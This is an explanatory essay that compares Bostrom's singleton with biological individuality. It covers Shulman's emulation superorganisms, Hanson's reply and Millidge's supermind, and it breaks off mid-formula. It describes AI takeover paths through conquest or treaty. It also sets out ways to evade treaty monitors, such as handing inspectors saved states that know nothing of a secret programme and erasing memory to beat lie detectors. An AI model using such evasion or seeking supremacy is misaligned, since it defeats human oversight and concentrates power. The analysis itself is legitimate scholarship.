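# Biological individuality and the singleton: would a unified AI collective be a single agent or a loose hierarchy?

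## Singletons and biological individuals: the two concepts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The term appears mostly in writing about the long-term future and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its opposite is a multipolar world, which has several top-level agencies, none able to overrule the others. Biologists study another kind of unity, in which units that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. They call this change an evolutionary transition in individuality. It has happened several times in the history of life, producing cells with a nucleus, animal bodies and honeybee colonies.

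Some writers on AI have joined the two ideas. They suggest that because AI systems can copy themselves and exchange information much more easily than people can, they may combine into larger minds roughly as cells combined into bodies, and that the largest such mind might be a singleton. The last step is open to doubt. Bodies contain parts that keep interests of their own, as in cancer, and an AI collective might likewise end up as a loose hierarchy, in which the top level coordinates some matters but the parts can veto, withdraw or resist enforcement. Whether the largest mind would be a singleton depends heavily on what each concept requires, and both are more complicated than their one-line definitions.

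### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In the world order he describes, the agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

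Whether something is a singleton also depends partly on whether other powers are close enough to interact with it. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach.

Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine whose existence and plans nothing else could threaten or thwart, and an uploaded human mind that enhanced itself and took over the world. All of these have something recognisable as a government or a ruler, but Bostrom also allows cases that have neither. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold basically the same values, he is willing to call those values, together with everyone who holds them, an "agency".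 A moral code that spreads because it benefits its followers could also constitute a singleton, if it prescribed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. The code requires followers to favour one another, and once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts do better by joining.

A singleton, Bostrom adds, "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might stay almost invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. It might even increase the diversity of its own parts if that helped it reach its goals. But if the definition holds, the parts must lack the means to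 overthrow the decision-maker at the top.

According to Bostrom, a dictatorship and a universal moral code share the ability to solve global coordination problems. These include arms races and a race to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone is competing for. He credits a model by the economist Robin Hanson with predicting such a space race where there is no singleton. He also mentions extreme inequality after one party gains a decisive technological lead, and evolutionary pressures that push a population toward a terrible outcome. A singleton could deal with those pressures by changing which traits lead to reproductive success.

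Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He cites as evidence the long historical growth of social units, from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and multinational organisations. He suggests that surveillance and AI might speed this up, while wider use of cryptography might hinder singletons that rely on strong central control.

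### Supremacy or coordination

These statements allow two readings of the concept. The definition includes the power to prevent any threat, which supports a demanding reading on which a singleton must be supreme. The remark about what all singletons share supports a weaker reading, on which the world need only be able to coordinate. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, is closer to the weaker reading, since it requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent" to constitute a singleton.

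A federation of powerful AI systems might end an arms race by treaty while each member keeps enough hardware and energy of its own to leave. As long as the treaty holds, the federation has solved a coordination problem of the kind Bostrom lists, so it is arguably a singleton on the weak reading, but on the demanding reading it is a multipolar world whose members happen to agree.

Bostrom's leaderless examples differ on this point. If the followers of the moral code can reliably detect and stop a defector, they jointly have the power the definition requires, even without a ruler. The example of converged values is less clear. Nobody challenges the order because nobody wants to, and the example leaves open whether anyone could stop a group whose values later drifted away from the rest.

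The difference matters in practice because most of what makes a singleton dangerous or durable depends on supremacy. Bostrom worries mainly that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. In a divided world, rivals may overtake or invade a state with ruinous policies, some of its people may emigrate, and the example of better-run neighbours may inspire reform. Those correctives remain wherever the parts can still leave or resist. Bostrom also suggests that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever, assuming security technology good enough to stop internal challenges from emerging. A coordinating body that its members can quit poses much less danger of ruining a whole civilisation, and it has no such guarantee of lasting.

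### How evolution makes new individuals

A biological individual, in the evolutionary sense, is a living unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, defines a transition in individuality as a change in the hierarchical level at which natural selection operates on a population. She does not specify a particular level or material, so her wording does not restrict the definition to cells or genes.

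The better-known phrase "major transition" is broader. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, the biologists who made it famous in a 1995 book, also applied it to the evolution of language. Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information*, sort such events into "fusions", in which independently reproducing entities combine into a unit whose parts must cooperate to reproduce, and "information leaps", which bring new ways of storing or passing on information. An information leap can happen without creating a new individual, so only fusions matter for the comparison with singletons.

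The usual examples of fusion are the eukaryotic cell, the multicellular body and the eusocial colony (a colony in which some members breed and others help to raise the young). The eukaryotic cell, the kind with a nucleus that makes up animals and plants, began when one cell swallowed another, perhaps 1.5 billion years ago. Our mitochondria descend from the swallowed cell. They supply our cells with energy and can no longer reproduce outside them. Multicellular bodies arose several times, probably each time because a cell divided and its daughter cells stayed attached. In a honeybee colony, the queen and the male drones reproduce, while the female workers build, forage and rear the queen's offspring.

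In each case, when the larger unit forms, the smaller ones partly lose their capacity to evolve independently. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, describes the smaller units as "de-Darwinized". The cells of a human body still vary, divide and pass traits to their daughter cells, so natural selection can still act on them. But an advantage that one skin cell gains over another has little long-term effect, because the skin cell's descendants die with the body. Long-term evolutionary success depends on how well the whole body survives and reproduces.

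How this starts is still something of a puzzle. Selection on wholes can explain why parts sacrifice themselves once wholes exist, but not the changes that first made the whole a unit. *Design for an Individual* (Watson, Levin and Buckley, 2022) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem and argues that the early changes must come "bottom-up", from selection on short-sighted parts that alter their relations with one another and in doing so give up their self-interest. It proposes, as a hypothesis, that evolution can organise these relations much as a neural network learns, with no central controller.

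### Like parts and unlike parts

In 2000, the biologist David Queller divided these transitions into two kinds. Fraternal transitions join similar units, usually close kin, such as the cells of one body or the sisters in a beehive. Egalitarian transitions join different kinds of units, such as the two partners in the eukaryotic cell. The parts cooperate for different reasons in each type of transition.

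In a fraternal transition the main reason is shared genes, and the argument has a simple mathematical form, known as Hamilton's rule. Suppose an animal can either help a relative raise *B* extra offspring or have *C* offspring of its own. Write *r*ₕ for its relatedness to the offspring it would help and *r*ₒ for its relatedness to its own. Selection favours helping when

*r*ₕ*B* > *r*ₒ*C*.

Among genetically identical cells, both relatednesses equal 1, so the rule reduces to *B* > *C*. In a family whose parents mate only with each other for life, a full sibling is as closely related to the helper as its own offspring would be, at 1/2, and the rule again reduces to *B* > *C*. The helper then passes on the most genes by doing whatever produces the most offspring in total. If the mother instead takes a new mate for every birth, the siblings are half-siblings, related at 1/4, and helping is favored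 only if it is more than twice as productive as breeding. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, report that obligate multicellularity and obligate eusociality, the forms in which members can no longer live independently, have evolved only where the two relatednesses were equal.

Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, points out that clones and families are still not equivalent. A body cell has no genetic stake in which of its sister cells produces the eggs or sperm, since they are all copies. A worker in an early insect colony did have a stake in who replaced the old queen. If she took over, she would raise her own offspring, at a relatedness of 1/2. If a sister did, she would help raise nieces and nephews, at 1/4 (or 3/8 in bees and ants, whose males hatch from unfertilised eggs). Bourke therefore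 argues that each caste has its own measure of genetic success to maximise, that the colony as a whole has none, and that colony-level adaptation appears where the castes' measures coincide.

Relatedness can't align the partners' interests in an egalitarian transition. A shared route into the next generation seems to do so instead. A symbiont that passes only from a host to the host's own offspring can spread only if the host reproduces, so whatever harms the host harms the symbiont. If it can also jump to other hosts, it gains less from cooperating. Different kinds of partners also bring different abilities from the start, whereas like units have to form a group first and specialise later. The alignment is never quite complete. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, stress that the partners keep distinct reproductive interests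 even when neither can reproduce without the other.

### The marks of an individual

Godfrey-Smith uses three criteria to judge whether a collective reproduces as a unit. The first is a bottleneck, a stage at which the life cycle narrows to a single cell. A human body starts from one fertilised egg, so its cells are closely related, and a mutation in that egg can alter the whole body. The bottleneck makes the cells within a body similar while leaving differences between bodies for selection to act on. The cells still aren't identical. Godfrey-Smith quotes a calculation by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers that, with about 10¹² cell divisions a day and roughly one mutation per billion copies of each genetic letter, every possible single-letter mutation occurs somewhere in a human body hundreds of times daily.

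Another mark is reproductive division of labour. In mammals a small line of cells, the germ line, produces eggs and sperm, and the rest of the body (the soma) does everything else. The queen and workers of a honeybee colony divide the work in a similar way. The remaining mark is integration, or how much the parts specialise and depend on each other to stay alive. A beehive has a lot of it and a buffalo herd very little.

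West and colleagues set a test with two conditions. First, the units must depend on one another, so that those which once replicated alone can now do so only as part of the group. Second, conflict within the group must be so slight that one can treat the group as pursuing a single goal. The conditions are independent, as real cases show. Honeybees meet both. Some social aphids have negligible conflict but are not mutually dependent, because their queens can still breed when the soldiers are gone. *Melipona* bees depend on one another but have too much conflict, since a wasteful 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens. Humans meet neither condition, and nor do slime moulds, whose free-living cells gather into a fruiting body in hard times.

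Honeybee colonies qualify as biological individuals only because of policing, in which the whole or its other parts stop a part from gaining at the group's expense. A worker bee can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into sons. She is related to her own sons by 1/2 and to the queen's sons by only 1/4, so she would gain by laying. But the queen mates with several males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a worker is related to a half-sister's sons by only 1/8. Each worker therefore does better if the others raise the queen's sons, and workers destroy one another's eggs.

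Biologists disagree about how much policing matters elsewhere. West and colleagues think it plays a limited role in fraternal transitions, except in the social insects, and Boomsma and Gawne hold that no major transition needed conflict reduction to get started. Bourke agrees about bodies, because the genetically identical cells in a small clump have no conflicting interests. He disagrees about insect colonies, where conflict over who succeeds the queen was probably present from the start. The two sides are closer than they sound, because nobody denies that conflict appears later, as bodies grow large enough to accumulate mutations and colonies become genetically mixed.

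### Degree or threshold

Godfrey-Smith treats his marks as matters of degree and scores collectives on each. Humans score high on all of them. An oak has much less separation between germ line and soma. A quaking aspen can spread by sending up new trunks from a shared root system. When it does, it also lacks the narrow bottleneck, and it is hard to say whether a hillside of aspens is one tree or hundreds. West and colleagues also expect "blurry edges", and add that a group can be unified on some matters but not others. A colony of the ant *Formica exsecta* behaves as a single unit when it forages or disposes of refuse, but its queen and workers are in open conflict over how many males and females to raise.

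Boomsma and Gawne reject this approach, at least as a way of finding where transitions begin. For them a major transition is irreversible. They would reserve the term superorganism, which covers a group whose members serve it as cells serve a body, for colonies with physically distinct castes and workers that never mate. Such colonies occur among ants, higher termites, vespine wasps and the bee group that includes honeybees. Bourke's counterexample is the naked mole-rat, a rodent that lives in colonies with a breeding queen and non-breeding workers. The workers' bodies do not irreversibly commit them to their role, yet neither breeders nor workers can raise offspring without the other. This mutual dependence seems too strong to dismiss, and it favours treating individuality as a matter of degree. Boomsma and Gawne's threshold still marks a real difference, because a part that has crossed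 it can no longer leave and live alone.

There is also more than one kind of individuality. In *Biological Individuals*, Wilson and Barker (2007) distinguish evolutionary individuals, which undergo selection, from physiological ones, which hold together as working systems. They cite a survey by the historians Scott Lidgard and Lynne Nyhart, who found 23 criteria of individuality in two centuries of literature. The most frequent was causal integration, cohesion or agency of the parts, which does not require reproduction. A tightly run AI collective that never reproduced might do well on that criterion but fail the evolutionary ones entirely.

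### Two meanings of "transition"

Bostrom and biologists use the word "transition" differently. In Bostrom's later work on machine superintelligence, "post-transition" means after machine intelligence has arrived, and he asks whether a world that was still multipolar at that point might later form a singleton. For a biologist, a lineage is past its transition when formerly independent units have become parts of a new individual, as happened long ago in the ancestors of jellyfish. An economy of competing AI systems would therefore be post-transition in Bostrom's sense even though it contained no new individual.

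Recent work applies the biological concept to AI. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes an article by Michael Hochberg and Paul Rainey on whether growing interdependence could turn people and AI into one integrated unit of selection. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey has since explained that the combined human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and transmit their organisation, so that selection could act on the combination. Heavy use of AI, or even dependence on it, wouldn't be enough.

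### The criteria side by side

| | Singleton | Biological individual |
|---|---|---|
| What is single | The decision-making agency at the top of a world order | The unit that reproduces and undergoes selection |
| The parts | May be independent agents with disparate goals | Can reproduce only through the whole, with little conflict among them |
| Threats from inside | The top can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy | Kinship, a shared route into the next generation or policing keeps conflict low |
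| Rivals outside | No independent rival within reach | No such condition |
| Control and organisation | Effective control of major features of the domain, such as taxation and territory | Integration, with division of labour in reproduction and often in other tasks |
| How it forms | Any route, including conquest, agreement or converging values | Evolution from units that once reproduced independently |
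| Matter of degree | Bostrom states the two powers without degrees | Yes for Godfrey-Smith and Bourke; Boomsma and Gawne look for a point of no return |

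## Copied minds as superorganisms: Shulman's argument and Hanson's reply

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that copied minds could cooperate much as the genetically identical cells of a body do. A whole brain emulation would be software that mimics a particular person's brain closely enough to do almost any mental work that person could do. Its operators could copy it easily and run it faster than a brain. Shulman cites a 2008 roadmap suggesting that emulation might be feasible by mid-century, and economic models in which emulations make the economy double every few weeks.

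Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. He argues that competition would favour such groups and that they would make it easier to form a singleton. The economist Robin Hanson thinks Shulman has shown much less than he claims.

### What willing deletion allows

People work unevenly because they get tired, bored and distracted. The operators of an emulation could save its state at regular intervals and pick the one in which it worked best. For each short task, they would start a copy from that state, let it finish, delete it and give its computing power to a fresh copy. If a job required background knowledge, one copy could learn it first, and the operators would save that copy's state as the new starting point. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or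 so. Workers who cared about their own survival would want to escape deletion, but the members of a superorganism would accept it.

He expects more from experiments. Operators could train thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Some discoveries would work only on the mind that produced them, so rivals couldn't use them. The more common these are, the further ahead a superorganism gets.

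Operators can test loyalty in much the same way. They put copies of a saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software directly, until they clearly understand that mind's motives. A copy's values might still drift once it has experiences of its own, so the operators delete it after a limited time and start another from the tested state. A superorganism could return to its single starting point every few hours, whereas a human body passes through its single-celled bottleneck only once and then accumulates mutations for decades.

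### Why a copy would agree

All of this depends on copies accepting deletion, and Shulman suggests several reasons they might. People who think psychological continuity is what matters in survival might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a night out. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Shulman admits that the question concerns a person's successors, not "copy-siblings" made from a common ancestor. An emulation might also accept deletion as a soldier accepts death, especially if other copies would carry on her projects.

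These attitudes needn't be common, because operators can choose whom to copy. The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar point against Hanson on Econlib (2016), asking why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. Emulations may also have their own reason to strengthen these attitudes. Suppose A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both. A's wishes are best served if B and C each care equally about both too. So even someone who cares only about her own future selves would want to train them to be devoted to each other.

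Copying alone doesn't produce this devotion. Bostrom, who takes up Shulman's idea in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), explains in an endnote that if Bob is selfish, his copy is selfish too, but each cares about himself. The analogy with cells fails here because identical cells share their evolutionary interests, whereas a selfish goal refers to whoever has it, so the copy's goal has a different object from the original's.

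Bostrom therefore treats commitment to a common goal, not common descent, as the essential property of a superorganism. Building one requires a partial solution to what he calls the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligent system does what its makers intend. The makers must be able to give many agents the same final goal, but they need not be able to choose freely what that goal is.

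Copies could also end up divided because they have different owners. In a later Econlib post, Caplan writes that emulations would belong to their human owners' teams and have no reason to form clans of their own. Two copies of the same obedient worker could then work loyally for rival firms.

### Competition and war

As long as a skilled emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, somebody can profit by making another copy, so copying continues until wages fall to roughly that cost. A lineage with even a modest productivity advantage can then outbid the others for computing power, and rivals that live on their wages can no longer afford to run. Shulman concludes that superorganisms of some kind could come to dominate an unregulated market. They could also fund research without relying on patents or copyright, which the developer of a better worker would normally need to stop others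 from copying it without a licence. The members of a superorganism could instead keep profits high by limiting how much they copy themselves.

Bostrom points out that the size of this advantage depends on the law. If the law forbids deleting emulations against their will, ordinary employers must pay to maintain obsolete workers indefinitely, while a superorganism's surplus members delete themselves. Where forced deletion is legal, superorganisms have a smaller advantage, but they still save on supervision and office politics and don't have to overcome workers' resistance to being deleted.

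A government could try to ban superorganisms. But if economies double every few weeks, Shulman argues, a country that allowed them could soon have a large economic and military lead over those that didn't. The others might lift their bans to avoid falling behind. If they kept the bans, the leading country might spread its own values as it grew, by force if necessary.

His war example shows why that force might be hard to deter. Two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and each could destroy the other completely by striking first, but the victim's retaliation would destroy 90% of the aggressor's inhabitants. If those inhabitants are self-concerned individuals, each faces a 90% chance of death, so they have a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism could regard the loss as routine, because it already deletes and replaces its members every day and the spoils of war would pay for new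 hardware.

A population reduced to a tenth of its size needs about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) to recover. At the growth rates Shulman cites, that might take two or three months if the saved copies and enough industry survive. A strike on chip factories could make the recovery much slower. Bostrom thinks digital minds with no fixed lifespan might tolerate even a slow recovery if they were planning on a cosmological timescale.

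### From many superorganisms to one order

None of this yet produces a singleton. A market can contain many superorganisms, and the war example begins with two powers. Shulman expects competition to make superorganisms predominate unless a singleton already controls the evolutionary pressures. Conquest is one way to get from many powers to a singleton, and he also describes a way to get there by agreement.

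Shulman's argument starts with the power a single state would have within its own borders. The state could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one tested, loyal mind, replacing each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work. There might be one such official for every other resident. Shulman notes that a state could use this power to ban weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution, but also to create a permanent totalitarian regime.

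He then imagines two states that distrust each other, each run by copies from a different superorganism. Both would like a treaty restricting dangerous technology, but each fears that the other will cheat and that foreign inspectors will spy. He proposes a joint monitoring team with copies from every lineage in the coalition. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering. They inspect the sensor feeds together and test everyone under the treaty for violations, and each has an independent way to alert the outside world. Messages must be public, and too short to hide a code. The operators regularly return the monitors to saved states so they forget any military secrets they have seen, unless the coalition needs the information to punish a violation. Shulman suggests that many superorganisms could form a global singleton by "scaling up these protocols".

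Emulations would have a strong motive to restrain competition. Without restraint, a lineage might have to accept a software change that raised its productivity but also its risk of insanity or altered values, because rivals who accepted the change would otherwise undercut it and drive it out of existence. Shulman thinks emulations would try to stop this race before colonists spread too far through space for anyone to govern. By the time they succeeded, though, competition might already have given the emulations quite inhuman values.

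### Hanson's reply

Hanson responded in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He finds two arguments in Shulman's paper. The first is a general claim that evolution leads to superorganisms because shared values bring large gains with few drawbacks. The second is that for emulations, which Hanson calls "ems", the drawbacks are especially small and the benefits especially large.

Hanson suspects that the general claim relies on picturing a mind's values as a small file. If it were one, storing the same file in every part of a large system would take no more resources than storing different ones. He doubts that a large mind's values can be separated so neatly from the rest of it. When the parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences might take a lot of resources.

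His evidence is that successful biological systems and human organisations often enforce shared values on a small scale but do so much less on a larger one. A single brain is more integrated than a family or species, and a firm more than a nation.

The biological evidence here is mixed. Khan (2007), in *Group selection & the bugs*, quotes a research summary reporting that insect species with large colonies tend to cooperate more elaborately than those with small ones and have less conflict over reproduction. A human body has trillions of cells, yet it is far better integrated than any herd. Integration therefore seems to drop at the boundary of the unit that selection acts on, rather than simply declining with the number of parts. An em superorganism would move that boundary. But the same summary also reports that *within* a species, colonies usually raise fewer young per head as they grow.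 So even a well-integrated unit loses some efficiency as it grows, which is roughly what Hanson's argument requires.

Hanson also thinks Shulman overrates shared values for coordination. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, for instance if they can't communicate in time, and agents with different values can coordinate through property rights, contracts and trade. Farmers long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them, and more efficient competitors often displaced them. An em could similarly agree, before anyone created it, to start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its upkeep. Selection would favour ems who accept such deals peacefully, but accepting them requires much less than devotion to a superorganism. Ems would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other ems from robbing or enslaving them. Once that system exists, extending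 it to dealings between copies of the same em would be easy.

This seems right about ordinary work, where a contract can achieve nearly everything Shulman wants from self-sacrifice. It is less convincing where no one can enforce a contract. Shulman explicitly includes such cases, including political action and protection against piracy, and in his war example no court has authority over the two powers.

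Relying on a single template also has drawbacks. If one central em permits only short-lived copies of itself, innovation may suffer. If the copies live longer and adapt to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The em that does best on average may be worse at each task than the best specialist. Bostrom's partial answer is to copy a mind with wide talents and train one copy in accounting and another in electrical engineering. That would give the group varied skills but not varied talents. He suggests that how large the remaining handicap is depends on the work and on how good the best all-rounder is. Large organisations need many kinds of people today partly because few people are very talented in many fields.

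Hanson's remaining objection to the loyalty tests is that genetic and cultural evolution have already adapted human minds to strongly loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably impair something else, such as mental agility. This is perhaps his weakest point, because the members of a human team usually had separate reproductive interests, and someone who gave up everything for the team would tend to leave fewer children. Selection therefore limited loyalty even where more of it would have done the mind no harm. An operator who chose which ems to copy could remove that limit.

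### How much larger than today?

Hanson concedes that shared values may make em organisations somewhat larger than ours. Copying a trained worker costs less than training another, so at some efficient scale all the workers in a range of jobs will be copies of the same highly trained em, and they will find it a bit easier to coordinate. But he sees no reason to expect these organisations to span a civilisation. Bostrom is also fairly cautious. He calls better control over motives one factor that could help a singleton form, but allows that machine intelligence might fragment the world instead.

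How far organisations would grow depends on what limits them now. In a very simple model, each member of an organisation of size *n* gains *g* ln *n* from its scale and bears coordination costs of *kn*. The net benefit per member is

*g* ln *n* − *kn*,

which is highest at *n* = *g*/*k*. Now suppose that differences in values cause a fraction *f* of the coordination costs, and that shared values eliminate that part for free. The best size becomes *g*/(*k*(1 − *f*)), which is 1/(1 − *f*) times as large as before. If *f* is one half, organisations double in size. If it is 99%, they grow a hundredfold, and as *f* approaches 1 the model no longer sets any limit short of the whole world. So Hanson can accept Shulman's mechanism and still expect only modest growth, if *f* is small or if shared values are expensive to maintain.

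Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, in effect puts *f* close to 1. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), he considers a company whose workers are all artificial general intelligences (AGIs) aligned with its chief executive's intentions. The company would avoid the costs of differing values, such as monitoring staff who pursue their own interests, and he thinks these make up almost all of its internal coordination costs. Considering efficiency alone, he sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the entire economy.

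But an organisation with no disagreements still has to gather local information and send decisions where they are needed. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, expects AI to make that easier too. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he describes firms in which millions of copies share everything they know, so that the firm looks like a single intelligence from outside. This would require the merging that Hanson thought difficult for ems. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI systems could merge by sharing weights, the numbers that store what a neural network has learned. A commenter there wonders whether this will still work once AI systems learn continually. The doubt seems reasonable, because copies that have each learned different things on the job are in much the same position as Hanson's specialised ems.

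Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that a developer that adds computing power can get a more than proportional increase in output, because it can run more copies and also make each copy more efficient. Hanson's "natural efficient scale of training" might therefore be very large. Dai expects some countries to put all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete those that refuse. But if several countries did this about equally well, the world would have a few enormous powers and no singleton.

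In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) accepts much of Shulman's picture of daily life. Short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work, at a half or a third of the usual cost, and ems think of a spur's end as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death. All the copies of one person form a clan, whose members trust each other more than identical twins do today. In a passage that Caplan quotes in the later Econlib post, Hanson says that a large clan might have billions of members. That would be more than the population of any country today, so "somewhat larger" is too weak a description.

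Clans are small, though, as a share of the em world. Hanson expects the thousand most productive ones to earn most of the wages, or about a tenth of a per cent each on average. Bostrom similarly adjusts the growth of political units for world population. A hunter-gatherer tribe had about a hundred members and the largest states now have over a billion, seven orders of magnitude more. But the tribe may have contained as much as a thousandth of everyone then alive, so the largest unit's share of humanity may have grown by only two orders. Measured by share, an average leading clan would be about as large as the tribe.

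The biggest units in Hanson's book are cities. Most ems might live in a handful of them, or even in one, because ems can meet in virtual reality without adding to traffic. He thinks only a few huge nations would then matter, though Caplan expects free-trade zones rather than national mergers. Shifting coalitions of clans dominate politics inside the cities. Hanson's scenario therefore comes close to a world-sized unit, but this results from easy communication and has little to do with shared values. He also says regulating copying worldwide would need strong surveillance, which he considers hard to manage.

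### Whether a treaty could do the rest

Shulman's monitoring teams are meant to provide that kind of surveillance, but Hanson's post does not discuss them. This is a serious gap in his reply, since a treaty could unite the world even if every superorganism stayed fairly small. Bostrom examines unification by treaty in *Superintelligence* and finds problems with verification, enforcement and bargaining.

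New technology would help people hide violations as well as detect them. Digital minds could design a weapon while leaving hardly any physical trace. Even a perfect lie detector might fail, because a leader could order subordinates to cheat and to conceal it from her, then erase her own memory of the order. States could commit to continually testing officials for any intention to cheat, but they would have to start before anyone had a chance to arrange such a deception. Shulman's scheme looks vulnerable to something similar, because a superorganism could offer the monitors a saved state with no knowledge of a secret weapons programme.

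Detection is also not always enough. The threat that the other parties will abandon the treaty can deter cheating, but not if a cheat would gain so much that it no longer cared what they did. The parties would then need an independent agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against them. Bostrom concludes that an agency able to do this where the vital security of rival states is at stake would in effect have to be a singleton. The parties could oversee the agency's design together, and if they were already superintelligent, they would have a better chance of designing one that served them all. Shulman's teams, by contrast, mostly watch and raise the alarm. If the coalition can't compel a lineage that they catch, it is still a loose hierarchy.

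The parties would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. In Bostrom's example, two people could split a dollar if they made a deal, but each insists on sixty cents, so neither gets anything. Some AI negotiators might be able to make irrevocable commitments and prove it. One that moved first could commit to rejecting any deal that gave it less than 99% of the gains, leaving the others to choose between 1% and nothing. The others might protect themselves by committing in advance to refuse unfair offers, but two uncompromising agents could then end up at war.

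Bostrom hopes negotiators would settle on some norm of fairness, and sees no clear reason why bargaining should delay an agreement for long if one is possible. A singleton might then arise by treaty almost immediately after the transition to machine intelligence. If the parties can't agree, he thinks they may fight, either endlessly or until one coalition wins and forms a singleton.

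## Millidge's argument that agency will move up to a single large mind

Shulman's superorganisms consist of complete human minds, each of which could in principle live alone. Beren Millidge, a researcher who blogs about AI and neuroscience, doubts that AI minds will stay complete. In July 2026 he argued that easy communication would lead them to hand most of their functions to one another, until the only self-sufficient agent left was the collective they formed, which he calls a supermind. In a September post, he asked whether anything inside a supermind would still count as an individual. Both posts are openly speculative, and in January he had thought a world of several rival AIs more likely.

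### Self-sufficient minds

Millidge describes human agency as autarkic, borrowing the economist's word for a country that does without trade. An autarkic agent contains everything it needs to survive, learn and set its own goals. Humans evolved with no markets or libraries to rely on, so each brain had to do a bit of everything. Brains also exchange information very slowly through language, which he compares to a single port from which one ship can leave each day.

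AI systems, by contrast, will start out able to copy themselves easily. Millidge expects them to pass their internal states directly to one another and to load skills much as a program loads a function from a library. A mind that needed to do some accounting could borrow just the part of another mind that does accounts, instead of learning accounting or consulting an accountant.

He also expects most minds to have less need for general agency. A mind can work out an answer from scratch (direct optimisation, in his terms) or reuse an existing one (amortised optimisation). He pictures a civilisation's knowledge as a sphere, with unsolved problems on the surface and stored answers inside. For a sphere of radius *r*, the ratio of volume to surface area is *r*/3, so doubling the radius doubles the stored knowledge per unsolved problem. In a mature civilisation, nearly all thinking would consist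 of looking up answers, and only a few specialists would reason from first principles.

Millidge admits that the sphere is only a metaphor. Real knowledge needn't grow like one, since an answer often raises several new questions. Looking things up can also be difficult or slow, because old formats stop working and a search across interstellar distances takes years. He therefore expects probes sent to distant galaxies to remain all-round agents, and compares them to a germ line that can rebuild the whole civilisation.

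Inside the civilisation, minds would be more like liver cells. A liver cell relies on the rest of the body for almost everything its free-living ancestors did for themselves, including reproduction. The body can still feed itself and reproduce. Self-sufficiency has therefore moved up from the cell to the body, and Millidge thinks the same could happen to minds.

### What decides where a mind ends

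In *The Nature of the Firm*, Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production. His answer, as Essential Scholars (2023) summarise it, was that firms reduce transaction costs, or "the cost of using the price system". Millidge applies this reasoning to the parts of a mind, arguing that a mind should outsource a function when getting it from another mind takes fewer resources than coordinating it internally.

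Better communication lowers both costs, so on its own it could move the boundary either way. Millidge notes that it has not broken the economy up into tiny subcontractors, and that firms and states have grown much larger. He thinks this is because contracting is difficult in ways that have little to do with payment. A manager can move an employee to another project straight away, whereas hiring a contractor requires a clearly defined job, a way to check the result and often a confidentiality agreement. Research is an extreme case, because nobody can specify a discovery in advance.

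Organisations can't grow forever because the people they delegate to have their own interests. In a talk in December 2025, Millidge asked why ancient Egypt never became a world empire. The pharaoh had to send a general to conquer new land, and the general might decide that he should be pharaoh. The officials who governed the land might keep the taxes. An AI in the pharaoh's position could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Growth would still need to bring some benefit, but it could do so in many ways. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* mentions fixed costs, network effects and the gains when monopolies merge and can charge each other only what an extra unit costs to make.

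Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a similar shift inside firms. They compare a firm in which headquarters owns the assets with one in which *N* local managers own them. Coordination from the centre multiplies the value of effort by λ, but headquarters can keep track of only *K* sites. A manager working without headquarters can achieve a fraction α of what she achieves with it. Central ownership is then better whenever

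λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

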